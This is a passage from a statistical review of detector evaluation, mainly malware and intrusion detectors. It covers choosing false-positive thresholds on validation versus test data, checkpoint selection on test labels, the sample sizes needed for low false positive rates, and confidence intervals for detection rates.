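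With 303,000 benign test files, chance alone would hardly move the curve at 1% FPR. It's less clear whether a threshold chosen before the test period would have kept the FPR near 1% during it. EMBER2018 also tested models on later files, and a LightGBM threshold set for a 1% FPR gave 1.8% on those files. Users of EMBER2024 could check this by holding back the last four training weeks, which contain 101,000 benign files, and setting the threshold on them.

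EMBER2024 also has a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. Joyce and colleagues combined these with the benign test files and measured areas under curves, which need no threshold. The area under the ROC curve was 0.954, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set. They don't give a TPR at 1% FPR for the challenge files. That TPR would have been easy to compare with the 94.48%, because both tests use the same benign files and so the same threshold gives the same FPR.

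### The case for test thresholds

Nguyen and colleagues object to individual points on the ROC curve, but they accept a whole curve drawn on test data as a valid measure of how well a model ranks files. But if the curve is a valid description of the ranking, so is each point on it. The TPR at 1% FPR on the test curve is misleading only when someone presents it as the performance a user would have had.

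For comparing models, a test threshold has the advantage of removing differences in FPR. Suppose that two detectors both behave exactly like Model A from the previous section, so neither is better. Their validation thresholds happen to land on opposite sides of a 1% target:

| | Realised FPR | TPR | TPR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.8% | 54% | 18% |
| Second detector | 1.2% | 60% | 22% |
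| Either detector, test threshold | 1.0% | 57% | 20% |

If the first detector were a standard model and the second a robust one, robust training would seem to have raised TPR under attack by four points. It would also seem to have improved detection of unaltered malware. That might make a reader suspicious, but the reader would need the realised FPRs to find out what happened. The comparison of SLIFER with GBDT-EMBER had the same problem, since their realised FPRs were a percentage point apart even though both thresholds were set for the same FPR on validation data.

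The main objection to setting the threshold on test data is that a stable FPR is part of a detector's quality. An operator with a firm limit on false alarms has to aim below it, and needs a wider margin if the realised FPR varies more. A wider margin means fewer detections. A threshold set on test data places every model exactly at the target FPR, so it favours models whose FPR is hard to control. Robust training might make the FPR more or less stable, but a comparison at test thresholds can't measure that effect.

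### Reporting both figures

The two procedures use the same trained models and scores, so researchers can report both with almost no extra work. Wang (2026) does so in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*. ATLAS is a particle detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and physicists must decide which stretches of its data, typically a minute long, are good enough to use. They waste data if they reject a good stretch and contaminate the analysis if they accept a faulty one.

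Wang inserted artificial faults into real data from 2015 and 2016, then tested several detection methods on 23,328 clean stretches and 7,293 faulty ones. Wang first set each method's threshold on clean data recorded earlier in the same year, targeting an FPR of 1%. Wang then set a second threshold on the clean test data, because methods with different realised FPRs can't be ranked by their TPRs.

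| Method | Realised FPR | TPR at that threshold | TPR at 1% FPR on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier using neighbouring stretches | 1.0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| The same classifier combined with the pattern scan | 1.1% | 40.2% | 39.3% |
| Trained classifier using one stretch at a time | 0.8% | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Scan for typical fault patterns | 1.0% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Comparison with averages of earlier runs | 19.4% | 27.0% | 5.4% |

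With thresholds set on earlier data, the comparison with earlier runs had a higher TPR than the pattern scan (27.0% versus 24.5%), but it also flagged nearly a fifth of the clean data. At an equal FPR, the comparison found only 5.4% of the faults, less than a quarter of what the scan found.

The same problem affects the comparison between the second and third methods, though less obviously. They seem to be 4.4 percentage points apart when thresholds are set on earlier data, but are only 0.5 points apart at an equal FPR. Most of the apparent gap came from a small difference in realised FPR, 1.1% against 0.8%.

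The test-set column can also mislead. When Wang trained the methods on 2015 data and tested them on 2016 data, the best classifier still found 38% of the faults at 1% test FPR, against 24% for the scan. But with the threshold from 2015, its realised FPR was 2.5%, so an operator would have had two and a half times as many false alarms as planned. The test-set figures alone would suggest that the classifier had coped well with the change of year. Wang concludes that the ranking was stable over time but the threshold wasn't.

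Even a realised FPR can hide variation if it is averaged over several periods. In the main experiment, the best classifier's overall FPR was 1.0%, exactly on target, but it ranged from 0.1% to 3.1% across the eight test periods. Researchers with data from several periods or sites should therefore report the realised FPR for each one as well as the overall rate.

### Two rules in one paper

Huang and colleagues used both procedures in *RS-Del*, but for different experiments. They adjusted every detector's base threshold to give a 0.5% FPR on the test set when they measured certificates, and on the validation set when they ran attacks.

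The certificate results are useful for comparing models. On one dataset, the unsmoothed model detected 98.2% of the malware at a 0.5% FPR, and the smoothed model with 99.5% deletion detected about 93%. The FPRs are equal, so the five-point loss can't be due to a stricter setting. Readers can compare certified TPRs at different deletion rates in the same way. However, these results don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have given the smoothed model an FPR of 0.5%.

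The thresholds in the attack experiments are ones that a user could have set. But the paper doesn't report realised FPRs alongside the attack results, so a slightly more lenient threshold could explain part of any difference in attack success rate. The effect is probably small here, because the researchers split each collection at random and the validation and test files therefore came from the same population. On one dataset, the GAMMA attack, which adds pieces of benign programs to malware, succeeded 99% of the time against the unsmoothed model and 54% against the smoothed one. A small difference in FPR is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could matter when results are close.

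Readers shouldn't combine the two sets of results into one calculation, for instance by subtracting a certified TPR from a TPR under attack to see how conservative the certificates are. Besides the thresholds, several other things differ:

- The attacked model used 97% deletion, while the main certificate results are for 99.5%.
- During direct attacks, the smoothed model voted over 100 altered copies of each file. In the certificate experiments it used 1,000 for the decision and 4,000 more for the certificate.
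- The certificates cover the whole test set, but the attacks used only 500 malicious files from one dataset and 100 from the other.
- The attack success rates leave out malware that the model missed from the start.

The simplest way to avoid the threshold problem is to set one threshold per model on validation data, use it for both certificates and attacks, and report the resulting false positive rate (FPR) on the test set. As a second comparison, the researchers could then report the certificate results again with all models at the same test FPR.

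### Choosing the model on test data

Setting the threshold on test data does not change the trained model, but some researchers go further and use the test labels to choose which model to report. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) checked nine published intrusion detectors for this practice. These detectors record how programs, files and network connections on a computer interact, and flag the ones that look like part of an attack.

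Four of the nine implementations used test labels directly. Orthrus and Velox used test results to choose among checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. ThreaTrace used test results to decide whether to accept a series of models. MAGIC chose its threshold from the test data to reach a set detection rate, although the MAGIC paper describes a threshold based on the FPR for benign data. Four other systems followed rules that didn't use the attack labels, and one had fixed cut-offs of unknown origin.

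To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained Orthrus and Velox 40 times each on data from two computers, CADETS and THEIA, and saved seven checkpoints per run. They compared the checkpoint with the best test score against the final checkpoint, which requires no choice. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many of the attacks a detector finds at different levels of precision (the share of its alarms that are real).

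| Computer | Detector | Best checkpoint on test data | Final checkpoint | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.155 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.292 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.331 |

The scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33, roughly half of each original score. Most of the lost score had come from picking the checkpoint where each run happened to do best on this particular test. If the cause had instead been training for too long, an earlier checkpoint would have been better for all the runs. The researchers tested this by choosing each run's checkpoint according to the average test score of the other 39 runs, and the results were within 0.04 of the final checkpoint's.

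Choosing the best of seven scores biases the result upwards because it favours lucky results. Fixing the FPR on test data is a different problem, because it does not favour a high TPR.

### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

In these experiments, selecting on test labels made both detectors' scores much too high but didn't change their order. Orthrus stayed ahead on CADETS and Velox stayed ahead on THEIA.

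The size of the lead was less reliable than the order. On CADETS, Orthrus led by 0.19 with selection on test data and by 0.10 without it. Someone deciding whether a robust model is worth its drawbacks needs to know the size of the difference as well as the order. The evidence for a stable order is also limited, since the main experiment covers only two detectors on two computers. In a wider set of 30 configurations, the average score fell in 26 without selection on test data, but the median fall was only 0.03. Such selection doesn't inflate every result equally, so close rankings could change.

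The risk is probably greater when researchers compare their own robust model with someone else's standard one. They may try many versions of the robust model and only one or two of the standard model. If they pick the best version of each on test data, the robust model has more chances of a lucky result.

Avoiding the test labels doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, as another experiment by Moon and colleagues shows. They gave a graph neural network and a simpler linear model only the type of each item, such as program or file. When they chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on benign validation data, the graph network had a large lead. When they used the final checkpoint or selected one using the test labels, the two were nearly equal. Benign validation error was lowest at the first checkpoint for six of the ten linear models. A software error also affected the linear models, so the experiment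 doesn't settle which design is better. But it shows that a validation rule can favor one model over another, and it's worth checking the ranking under a second rule.

### Six reporting requirements

Moon and colleagues turn their findings into six requirements whose initials spell STRICT. They wrote the requirements for intrusion detectors, but most apply to any comparison of detectors.

| Requirement | What researchers should do |
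|---|---|
| Strict labels | Name the set of labels, and count a detection only if the flagged item itself has the attack label |
| Top-B budgets | Report precision and the share of attacks found among the B highest-scoring items, with B chosen in advance, and report results at the detector's own threshold separately |
| Replicated members | Train the model several times, and report the number of runs, the mean, an uncertainty interval and the range |
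| Independent selection | State in advance which data will determine the checkpoint, settings and threshold, and don't use the test set's attack labels |
| Chronological splits | Train on the earliest data, validate on later data and test on the latest |
| Transparent scores | Release the score of every item from every training run, with the labels and settings needed to check the results |

The first requirement addresses a problem in how some papers count detections. ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on CADETS and had a precision of 93.8% under its own scoring method, which counts an alarm as correct if it is within two steps of an attack item. Only seven of the 994 flagged items were themselves labeled as attacks.

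The second requirement is similar to Wang's double report. Researchers can rank all the test items and take the top 100 only after the test, much like setting a threshold on the test set. Moon and colleagues accept this as a measure of ranking if researchers separately report the results at the detector's own threshold. But fixing the number of alarms doesn't fix the FPR. If one detector's top 100 contains 60 attack items and another's contains 20, the first has 40 false alarms and the second has 80.

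The fourth requirement allows labelled attacks in the validation set, as long as they are separate from the test set. Developers of robust models often need attacked examples to choose training settings, and they can use the ones in the validation set without contaminating the final test.

Meeting all six is difficult. Moon and colleagues say they only partly met the last three. They reused some settings without knowing how earlier researchers had chosen them, one of their datasets wasn't in chronological order, and they released the data needed to check thresholds for only four configurations.

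## How many benign examples a low false positive rate needs

For a 0.5% target, the threshold from Huang and colleagues' 7,012 benign validation files is the 36th-highest score. Another random sample of 7,012 files would have a different 36th-highest score, which would give the same detector a different FPR. The likely gap between the detector's FPR and the target depends on the number of benign files and the target, but not on the detector.

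### The distribution of the true FPR

A threshold's true FPR is the share of all benign files that score above it, including files nobody has collected. Suppose a researcher draws n benign files independently, no two scores are equal, and the m-th highest score becomes the threshold. The distribution of the true FPR follows in four steps:

1. For each file, let u be the share of all benign files that score higher. A file that outscores 99% of them has u = 0.01.
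2. For a randomly drawn file, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because exactly 1% of files are in the top 1%, 2% are in the top 2%, and so on. This is true for every detector.
3. The file with the m-th highest score has the m-th smallest u. Its score is the threshold, so its u is the true FPR.
4. The true FPR is above x only if fewer than m of the n files have a u below x. Each file has a u below x with probability x, so the binomial formula gives the chance:

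P(true FPR > x) = sum over j from 0 to m − 1 of C(n, j) × x^j × (1 − x)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j files from n.

Statisticians call this the Beta(m, n + 1 − m) distribution. Its mean is m/(n + 1), because the n values of u divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the m-th value lies at the end of the first m gaps. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance for a target α as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At low FPRs, the standard deviation is therefore roughly the mean divided by the square root of m.

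For the 7,012 files and a 0.5% target, m is 36. The true FPR averages 0.51% and has a 95% chance of lying between 0.36% and 0.69%. Model A, the hypothetical detector from the earlier examples, would catch 43% of malware at the lower end and 51% at the upper end. Two equally good detectors could therefore appear several percentage points apart by chance. The gap will usually be smaller if both thresholds are set on the same files, because their sampling errors are then partly shared.

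For a 0.1% target, m is 8, and the 95% range is 0.05% to 0.21%. Model A's TPR would be 21% at the low end of that range and 36% at the high end.

Adding benign examples narrows the range slowly. Huang and colleagues' second dataset had 13,961 benign validation files, about twice as many as the first, but the range for a 0.5% target narrows only to 0.39–0.63%. *FARE* (2026), a paper on catching providers who swap one image generator for another, gives ranges for 10,000 calibration images of 0.37–0.65% for a 0.5% target and 0.05–0.17% for a 0.1% target.

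The FPR measured on a test set depends on chance in both the validation sample, which sets the threshold, and the test sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that this measured rate follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. Huang and colleagues had 6,999 benign test files in the first dataset. A threshold set for 0.5% on the validation files would usually flag between 21 and 54 of them, for a measured FPR of 0.30% to 0.77%, so a measured FPR of 0.7% would be weak evidence that anything had gone wrong. Setting the threshold on the test files would make the measured FPR 0.5%, but the true FPR would still be about as uncertain as with a validation threshold.

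### When the files are not independent

These calculations assume independent files, but many collections have fewer independent files than total files. Huang and colleagues took the benign files in their first dataset from a single Windows 7 machine with just over 300 software packages installed. Files from the same package probably resemble each other, so one unusual package could put many files above the threshold at once. Because the researchers split the files at random, the formula is still a good guide to the FPR on their own test set. For software from new packages, the 7,012 files give a less precise estimate of the FPR than 7,012 independent files would.

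*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) tests for a hidden signal in generated text. Its detector was calibrated on 16,384 texts without the signal, in 512 groups. The paper records only the highest score in each group and counts 512 examples rather than 16,384. Similarly, Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, recommends counting factory images by batch if images from one batch are alike.

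### Using the highest validation score

Some detectors flag anything that scores above every benign validation example. This is the case m = 1, and the average FPR has a simple explanation. Put one new benign example together with the N_val validation examples. If all come from the same population, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1/(N_val + 1) chance of triggering a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms among N_test benign test examples is therefore

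N_test / (N_val + 1).

*Towards Computational Provenance* uses this rule, and its 512 groups give a false alarm probability of at most 1/513, or about 0.2%.

With this rule, the FPR depends on the amount of validation data. Moon and colleagues retrained two intrusion detectors that use it, Orthrus and Velox. For one trained model on the computer CADETS, they kept the test scores fixed and drew 100 random subsets of the validation data at each size. Shrinking the validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464. Someone comparing this model with another could have seen a large difference in false alarms caused only by the amount of validation data.

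The length of the test period matters too, because these detectors give each program or file its highest score over the whole period. A longer test gives every item more chances to exceed a threshold set on a shorter test.

Even with the same amount of validation data, the rule is a poor basis for comparing detectors because a single score determines each threshold. With 7,012 files, the 95% range for the true FPR runs from 0.0004% to 0.05%, a factor of almost 150. If two detectors' thresholds were independent, one detector's true FPR would be at least ten times the other's about 18% of the time.

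### Thresholds that meet the target on average

Split conformal prediction, a popular method for setting thresholds, multiplies the target FPR α by n + 1, rounds down to get K, and flags only inputs that score above the K-th highest benign score. The FPR then has a Beta distribution with mean K/(n + 1), so it is guaranteed to average no more than α.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to decide whether a language model has memorized a passage from its training data. Comparable passages that weren't in the training data serve as the benign examples. Cooper and colleagues point out that n benign examples can support FPRs only in steps of 1/(n + 1). If the target FPR is below 1/(n + 1), K is zero and the test never flags anything.

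The guarantee covers only the average FPR. For the 7,012 files and a 0.5% target, K is 35, so the conformal threshold is the 35th-highest score instead of the 36th. This lowers the average FPR from 0.513% to 0.499%, just below the target, but the true FPR still has a 47% chance of exceeding 0.5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the method controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the tail determines how often a researcher gets a bad threshold.

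Standard advice on sample size can also mislead at low FPRs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. With a 10% target, the true FPR will then be roughly 8% to 12%, which is often good enough. With a 0.1% target, K is 1, so the conformal threshold is the highest score and has the problems just described. The true FPR has a 37% chance of exceeding the target and could be three times the target.

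### Staying below the target with 95% confidence

An operator with a firm limit on false alarms needs a threshold whose true FPR is unlikely to exceed the limit. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with about half of the points benign, and set an ordinary threshold for a 5% FPR on each dataset. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

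Their solution, which they call the umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that gives scores, has four steps:

1. Set aside some benign examples, by default half, and train the classifier on everything else.
2. Choose the maximum FPR α and the acceptable chance δ of exceeding it.
3. For each m, use the binomial formula above to calculate the chance that the m-th highest held-out benign score has a true FPR above α.
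4. Use the largest m for which this chance is at most δ.

Choosing the largest m gives the lowest threshold that meets the requirement, and so the highest TPR. The algorithm can also repeat the random split several times and let the resulting classifiers vote, but the proof covers only a single split. Tong and colleagues' evidence for the voting version comes from simulations.

For the 7,012 files and a 5% risk, the algorithm allows 25 validation files above the threshold at a 0.5% target, compared with 35 under the ordinary rule. At a 0.1% target, it allows 2, compared with 7 under the ordinary rule.

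With too few benign examples, no threshold qualifies. The safest one available is the highest benign score. It exceeds the limit only if none of the n examples came from the top α of the population, which has a probability of (1 − α)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum sample:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| Maximum FPR | Benign examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
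| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The minimum number of held-out benign examples is roughly three divided by the target false positive rate. Tong and colleagues' paper swaps the numbers for two cases. A 10% limit with a 5% risk needs 29 examples, and a 5% limit with a 10% risk needs 45. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee requires no minimum amount of training data, although poor training will lower the TPR.

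The idea behind the threshold goes back at least to work by Samuel Wilks in 1941. Deng applies it to cameras that look for defects in manufactured parts. With 150 normal images, Deng could support a false positive limit of 1.98% or higher at 95% confidence. Even a threshold set at the highest score among those images would give only 78% confidence of meeting a 1% limit, and only 14% for a 0.1% limit. *HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package, extends the method to problems with more than two ordered classes.

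### What the guarantee costs

Deng's results show how far below the limit the average FPR must be for a threshold to carry a guarantee. With 150 images, a 10% limit and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the threshold is the ninth-highest score, and the Beta distribution predicts an average FPR of 9/151, or 6.0%. Deng measured average FPRs between 4.8% and 6.8% for nine combinations of detector and image type. On a second dataset, one of six thresholds had a realised FPR of 12.3%, which is above the limit, but the guarantee allows occasional failures like this.

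The loss in TPR depends on the number of benign files. The following table shows Model A with a 0.1% limit on the false positive rate and 95% confidence. A threshold with a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% would give it a TPR of 28%.

| Benign validation files | Files allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR | Model A's TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 18% |
| 7,012 | 2 | 0.043% | 20% |
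| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% | 27% |

Using the guaranteed threshold reduces Model A's detections by more than a third at the minimum sample size, but by almost nothing with a million files. The loss also depends on the detector. With 7,012 files, moving from the ordinary threshold to the guaranteed one lowers Model A's TPR from about 29% to 20%, but Model B's only from 49% to 43%, because B's malware scores are more spread out.

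Researchers should therefore use the same rule, the same δ and the same number of benign files for every model in a comparison.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee in practice in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor reads a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold. In one experiment on detecting mistakes in solutions to math problems, the threshold that controlled false alarms on average caught more mistakes than the one that controlled them with high probability. They recommend the stricter, high-probability guarantee when a violation would have serious consequences and there is enough calibration data.

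### Simpler safety margins

A simpler precaution is the margin that Nguyen and colleagues used, aiming for 0.9 times the target FPR. For the 7,012 files, the four rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Files above threshold, 0.5% target | Chance of exceeding 0.5% | Files above threshold, 0.1% target | Chance of exceeding 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35 | 54% | 7 | 60% |
| Split conformal | 34 | 47% | 6 | 45% |
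| 0.9 times the target | 31 | 28% | 6 | 45% |
| Umbrella algorithm, 5% risk | 25 | 5% | 2 | 3% |

A fixed 10% margin is too small for a dataset of this size. It gives about 95% confidence only when the number of benign files times the target FPR reaches roughly 270, which means 270,000 benign files for a 0.1% target. With far more files, the margin is larger than necessary and loses detections.

LightGBM exceeded its 0.1% false positive target on the Sophos data despite this margin. Nguyen and colleagues had about 2.5 million validation files, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. The benign test files must have differed from the benign validation files in some way that raised LightGBM's scores, and no margin based on sample size protects against that.

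Another option is to add a general error bound to the target. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives one based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error at every threshold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR exceeds the target by no more than

√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

For 7,012 files and δ = 5%, this margin is 1.6 percentage points. A threshold set for a 0.5% FPR would therefore only be guaranteed an FPR of at most 2.1%, and reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million benign files. The bound covers all thresholds together, so it is useful for choosing the FPR after seeing the data. For a low target chosen in advance, the exact binomial calculation is much better.

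### Does a product of 100 make an FPR reliable?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest multiplying the size of the test set by the FPR. If the result is below 100, the reported TPR at that FPR is unlikely to be accurate. Only benign files can produce false positives, so it makes more sense to count only those. The check is also worth applying to the validation set, because the threshold is chosen there.

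The Beta distribution shows what the number 100 achieves. Here is Model A at a 0.1% target again:

| Benign files × FPR | Benign files | 95% range of true FPR | Model A's TPR over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.05–0.17% | 21–33% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.08–0.12% | 26–30% |

When the number of benign examples times the target FPR is 100, the true FPR is usually within about 20% of the target, and Model A's TPR is usually within about two points of its value at an FPR of exactly 0.1%. This is precise enough to rank two detectors whose TPRs are ten points apart, but not two that are one point apart. The uncertainty shrinks steadily as the product grows, so 100 is not a special cutoff. The table leaves out the sampling error in the TPR that comes from the limited number of positives.

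By this standard, many published results use too few benign files. Huang and colleagues' 7,012 files give only 35 expected false positives at a 0.5% FPR. Nguyen and colleagues' own results fall short at their lowest target, 0.001%, where the 2.8 million benign files in the Sophos test set give only 28. At that target, LightGBM flagged 11 benign test files and the neural network flagged 12, so their FPRs are very uncertain. However, their TPRs were 10% and 80%, which are far enough apart to compare the two models without precise FPRs.

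The rule of 100 also requires about 33 times as many benign files as the umbrella algorithm's minimum, because the two serve different purposes. With 2,995 benign files, an operator can be 95% sure that the false positive rate stays below 0.1%, but has little idea how far below.

### Ties and coarse scores

The Beta distribution requires that no two benign files have the same score, but the guarantees still hold with ties if the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Files tied with the threshold then pass, so ties can only make the true FPR lower than the formula gives. Deng proves this for the 95% guarantee, and Cooper and colleagues prove it for the average one.

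A detector that also flags scores equal to the threshold can exceed the target FPR when scores are tied. Suppose 400 of the 7,012 benign files have the maximum score of 1.0, so the 36th-highest score is also 1.0. Flagging only scores above 1.0 catches nothing, while flagging scores of 1.0 gives an FPR of 5.7%, so no threshold gives an FPR close to 0.5%.

Ties can also waste part of the allowance for false alarms without anyone noticing. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a classifier for detecting AI-written emails that pass on malicious instructions. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score of 192 legitimate replies, which should have allowed up to three false alarms. There were none, so the top four scores must have been equal. The same happened with replies from a second language model.

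Yes-or-no judges are the extreme case because a fixed verdict has no threshold to adjust. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to reject invalid mathematical proofs while limiting how many valid proofs were rejected by mistake. On one set of problems, a single yes-or-no judgment from gpt-oss-120b couldn't meet a 5% limit, so the only option was to accept every proof and catch no errors. The researchers then asked the model repeatedly and used the share of rejections as a score. This is slow, but it gave them a usable threshold, and the model rejected 38% of the invalid proofs within the same limit.

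### Interpolated rates that no threshold produces

A finite set of scores gives an ROC curve made of separate points, and software often draws straight lines between them. An FPR read from such a line can be badly wrong. Xiao found that DonkeyRail's published code read FPRs this way whenever the requested threshold wasn't one of the observed scores. For one version of the classifier, the reported FPR at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.50. Counting the decisions gave 23 false alarms among 1,500 benign examples, an FPR of 0.015.

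That version was a decision stump, which splits the data once on a single measurement, so it gives only two scores. A threshold below both scores flags everything, for an FPR of 100%, and any threshold between them gives 1.5%. A line between these two points passes through 50%, which no threshold can produce. The counted FPR differed from the reported one in 19 of the 21 versions Xiao checked, though the error was small for a version with finer scores (2.2% reported, 1.9% counted).

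The area under that finer version's curve was correct, so it would not have revealed the mistake. The reliable method is to apply the threshold to every benign file and count the alarms. Many common quantile functions can cause a milder version of the same problem because they place the threshold between two neighbouring scores. This hardly matters when hundreds of benign files lie above the threshold, but it can matter when only two or three do, because the highest scores are often far apart.

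## Confidence intervals for detection rates and for differences between models

A test set gives one estimate of a detector's FPR and TPR, and another sample of files would give slightly different ones. A confidence interval shows how large that sampling error could be. The interval is easy to calculate for the FPR at a fixed threshold. It is harder to calculate for the TPR at a fixed FPR, because the threshold is also estimated, and harder still for the difference between two models.

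### Exact intervals for the FPR

If a detector flags 35 of the 6,999 benign test files in Huang and colleagues' first dataset, its measured FPR is 0.50%. The standard exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true FPR. The lower limit is the FPR at which 35 or more false positives would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper limit is the FPR at which 35 or fewer would have the same chance.

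| False positives in 6,999 files | Measured FPR | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.50% | 0.35–0.69% | 0.66% |
| 7 | 0.10% | 0.04–0.21% | 0.19% |
| 0 | 0% | 0–0.05% | 0.04% |

The one-sided limit suits an operator who only worries about the FPR being too high. Even with no observed false positives, the true FPR could be 0.04%, which would mean 400 false alarms in a million benign files.

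These intervals assume that the files are independent and that the researcher fixed the threshold without using them. If the researcher had adjusted the threshold until it flagged 35 of these files, they would have chosen the count rather than measured it, and the true FPR would follow the Beta distribution described in the previous section. If the researcher had tried several thresholds or models and kept the one with the fewest false positives, the whole interval would probably be too low.

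The same method gives an interval for the TPR at a fixed threshold, using the malicious test files. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes that the measured FPR and TPR are independent because they come from different files, so their intervals can easily be combined into a rectangle on the ROC plot. If each side is a 97.5% interval, the rectangle contains both true rates about 95% of the time.

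### Why a TPR at a fixed FPR has two sources of error

"TPR at 0.1% FPR" normally means the TPR at the threshold whose true FPR is exactly 0.1%. Nobody knows that threshold. The researcher estimates it from benign files, then estimates the TPR from malicious ones, and both steps add error. The variance of the result is approximately

Var ≈ β(1 − β)/n₁ + R′(α)² × α(1 − α)/n₀,

where:

- α is the target FPR and β is the true TPR at that FPR.
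- n₁ is the number of malicious test files.
- n₀ is the number of benign files used to set the threshold.
- R is the ROC curve, so β = R(α), and R′(α) is its slope at α, meaning how fast the TPR rises as the FPR rises.

The first term is the binomial variance of a measured proportion. In the second term, α(1 − α)/n₀ is roughly the variance of the threshold's true FPR, and multiplying it by the squared slope converts it into a variance in TPR.

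Suppose a researcher sets Model A's threshold on 7,012 benign files and tests it on 6,905 malicious ones. At a 0.1% FPR, the slope of its ROC curve is about 100, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the FPR changes the TPR by about one percentage point. The following table gives the standard deviation of the TPR from each source of error for Models A and B, in percentage points.

| Model and target FPR | Slope of ROC curve | Error from threshold | Binomial error |
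|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.1% | 100 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| A, 1% | 15 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| A, 5% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B, 0.1% | 59 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The correct interval for Model A's TPR at 0.1% FPR runs from about 20% to 35%. If we left out the threshold error, it would run from about 27% to 29%. Collecting more malware would barely narrow the correct interval, because nearly all the error comes from the benign files. Doubling the number of benign files would cut the threshold error to 2.7 points.

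The narrow interval is still correct for estimating how much malware this particular threshold catches. In the paper on *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, the interval for the TPR of one clinical score was 26.0–54.0% at a specific threshold and 32.8–68.8% at a fixed FPR of 10%. An operator who has already installed a threshold needs the first kind, along with an interval for the FPR, but comparing models at an equal FPR requires the second.

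A plot can hide how uncertain a detection rate is at a low FPR. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) points out that a confidence band looks deceptively narrow where the ROC curve is steep, and the curve is usually steepest at low FPRs. It's safer to report the confidence limits as numbers.

### What medical researchers learned about this interval

Medical researchers worked on this problem decades before most of the malware papers discussed here. They call the TPR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity, and often want to know the sensitivity of a blood test or scan at a fixed specificity. Linnet showed in 1987 that treating the estimated threshold as exact gives intervals that contain the true sensitivity far less often than they should. Zhou and Qin (2003) state in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity* that the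 two-part formula follows from Linnet's correction.

Linnet's correction requires an estimate of how densely the scores lie near the threshold, which is hard to get from a small sample. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, avoided this estimate by using the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing from the existing one with replacement. They used a version that corrects for bias and skew.

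Zhou and Qin found that this version could also fail. In one simulation with 20 patients in each group, its 95% interval contained the true sensitivity only 71% of the time. In a real example, a skin examination had an estimated sensitivity of 71% at 90% specificity, based on 21 patients with melanoma and 51 without. The bootstrap interval ran from 100% to 100%, so it excluded the estimate.

Zhou and Qin's method resamples the two groups separately and recalculates the threshold each time. It also adds roughly two imaginary detections and two imaginary misses, which steadies the result when the sample is small. In the simulation, its interval contained the true sensitivity 93% of the time, and for the skin examination the interval was 29–93%. The method still performed poorly when the true sensitivity was at least 95% and the samples were small. *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity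 at a fixed level* (2017) describes it as the method previously recommended as best and proposes two more.

These simulations used FPRs of 10% and 20%, far above the usual targets for malware. But their samples had only 20 to 50 healthy patients, so only about 2 to 10 patients lay above the threshold. That is similar to the 7 files above a 0.1% threshold set on 7,012 benign files. The warnings about small samples therefore also apply to malware tests with thousands of files.

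### Where the approximation weakens

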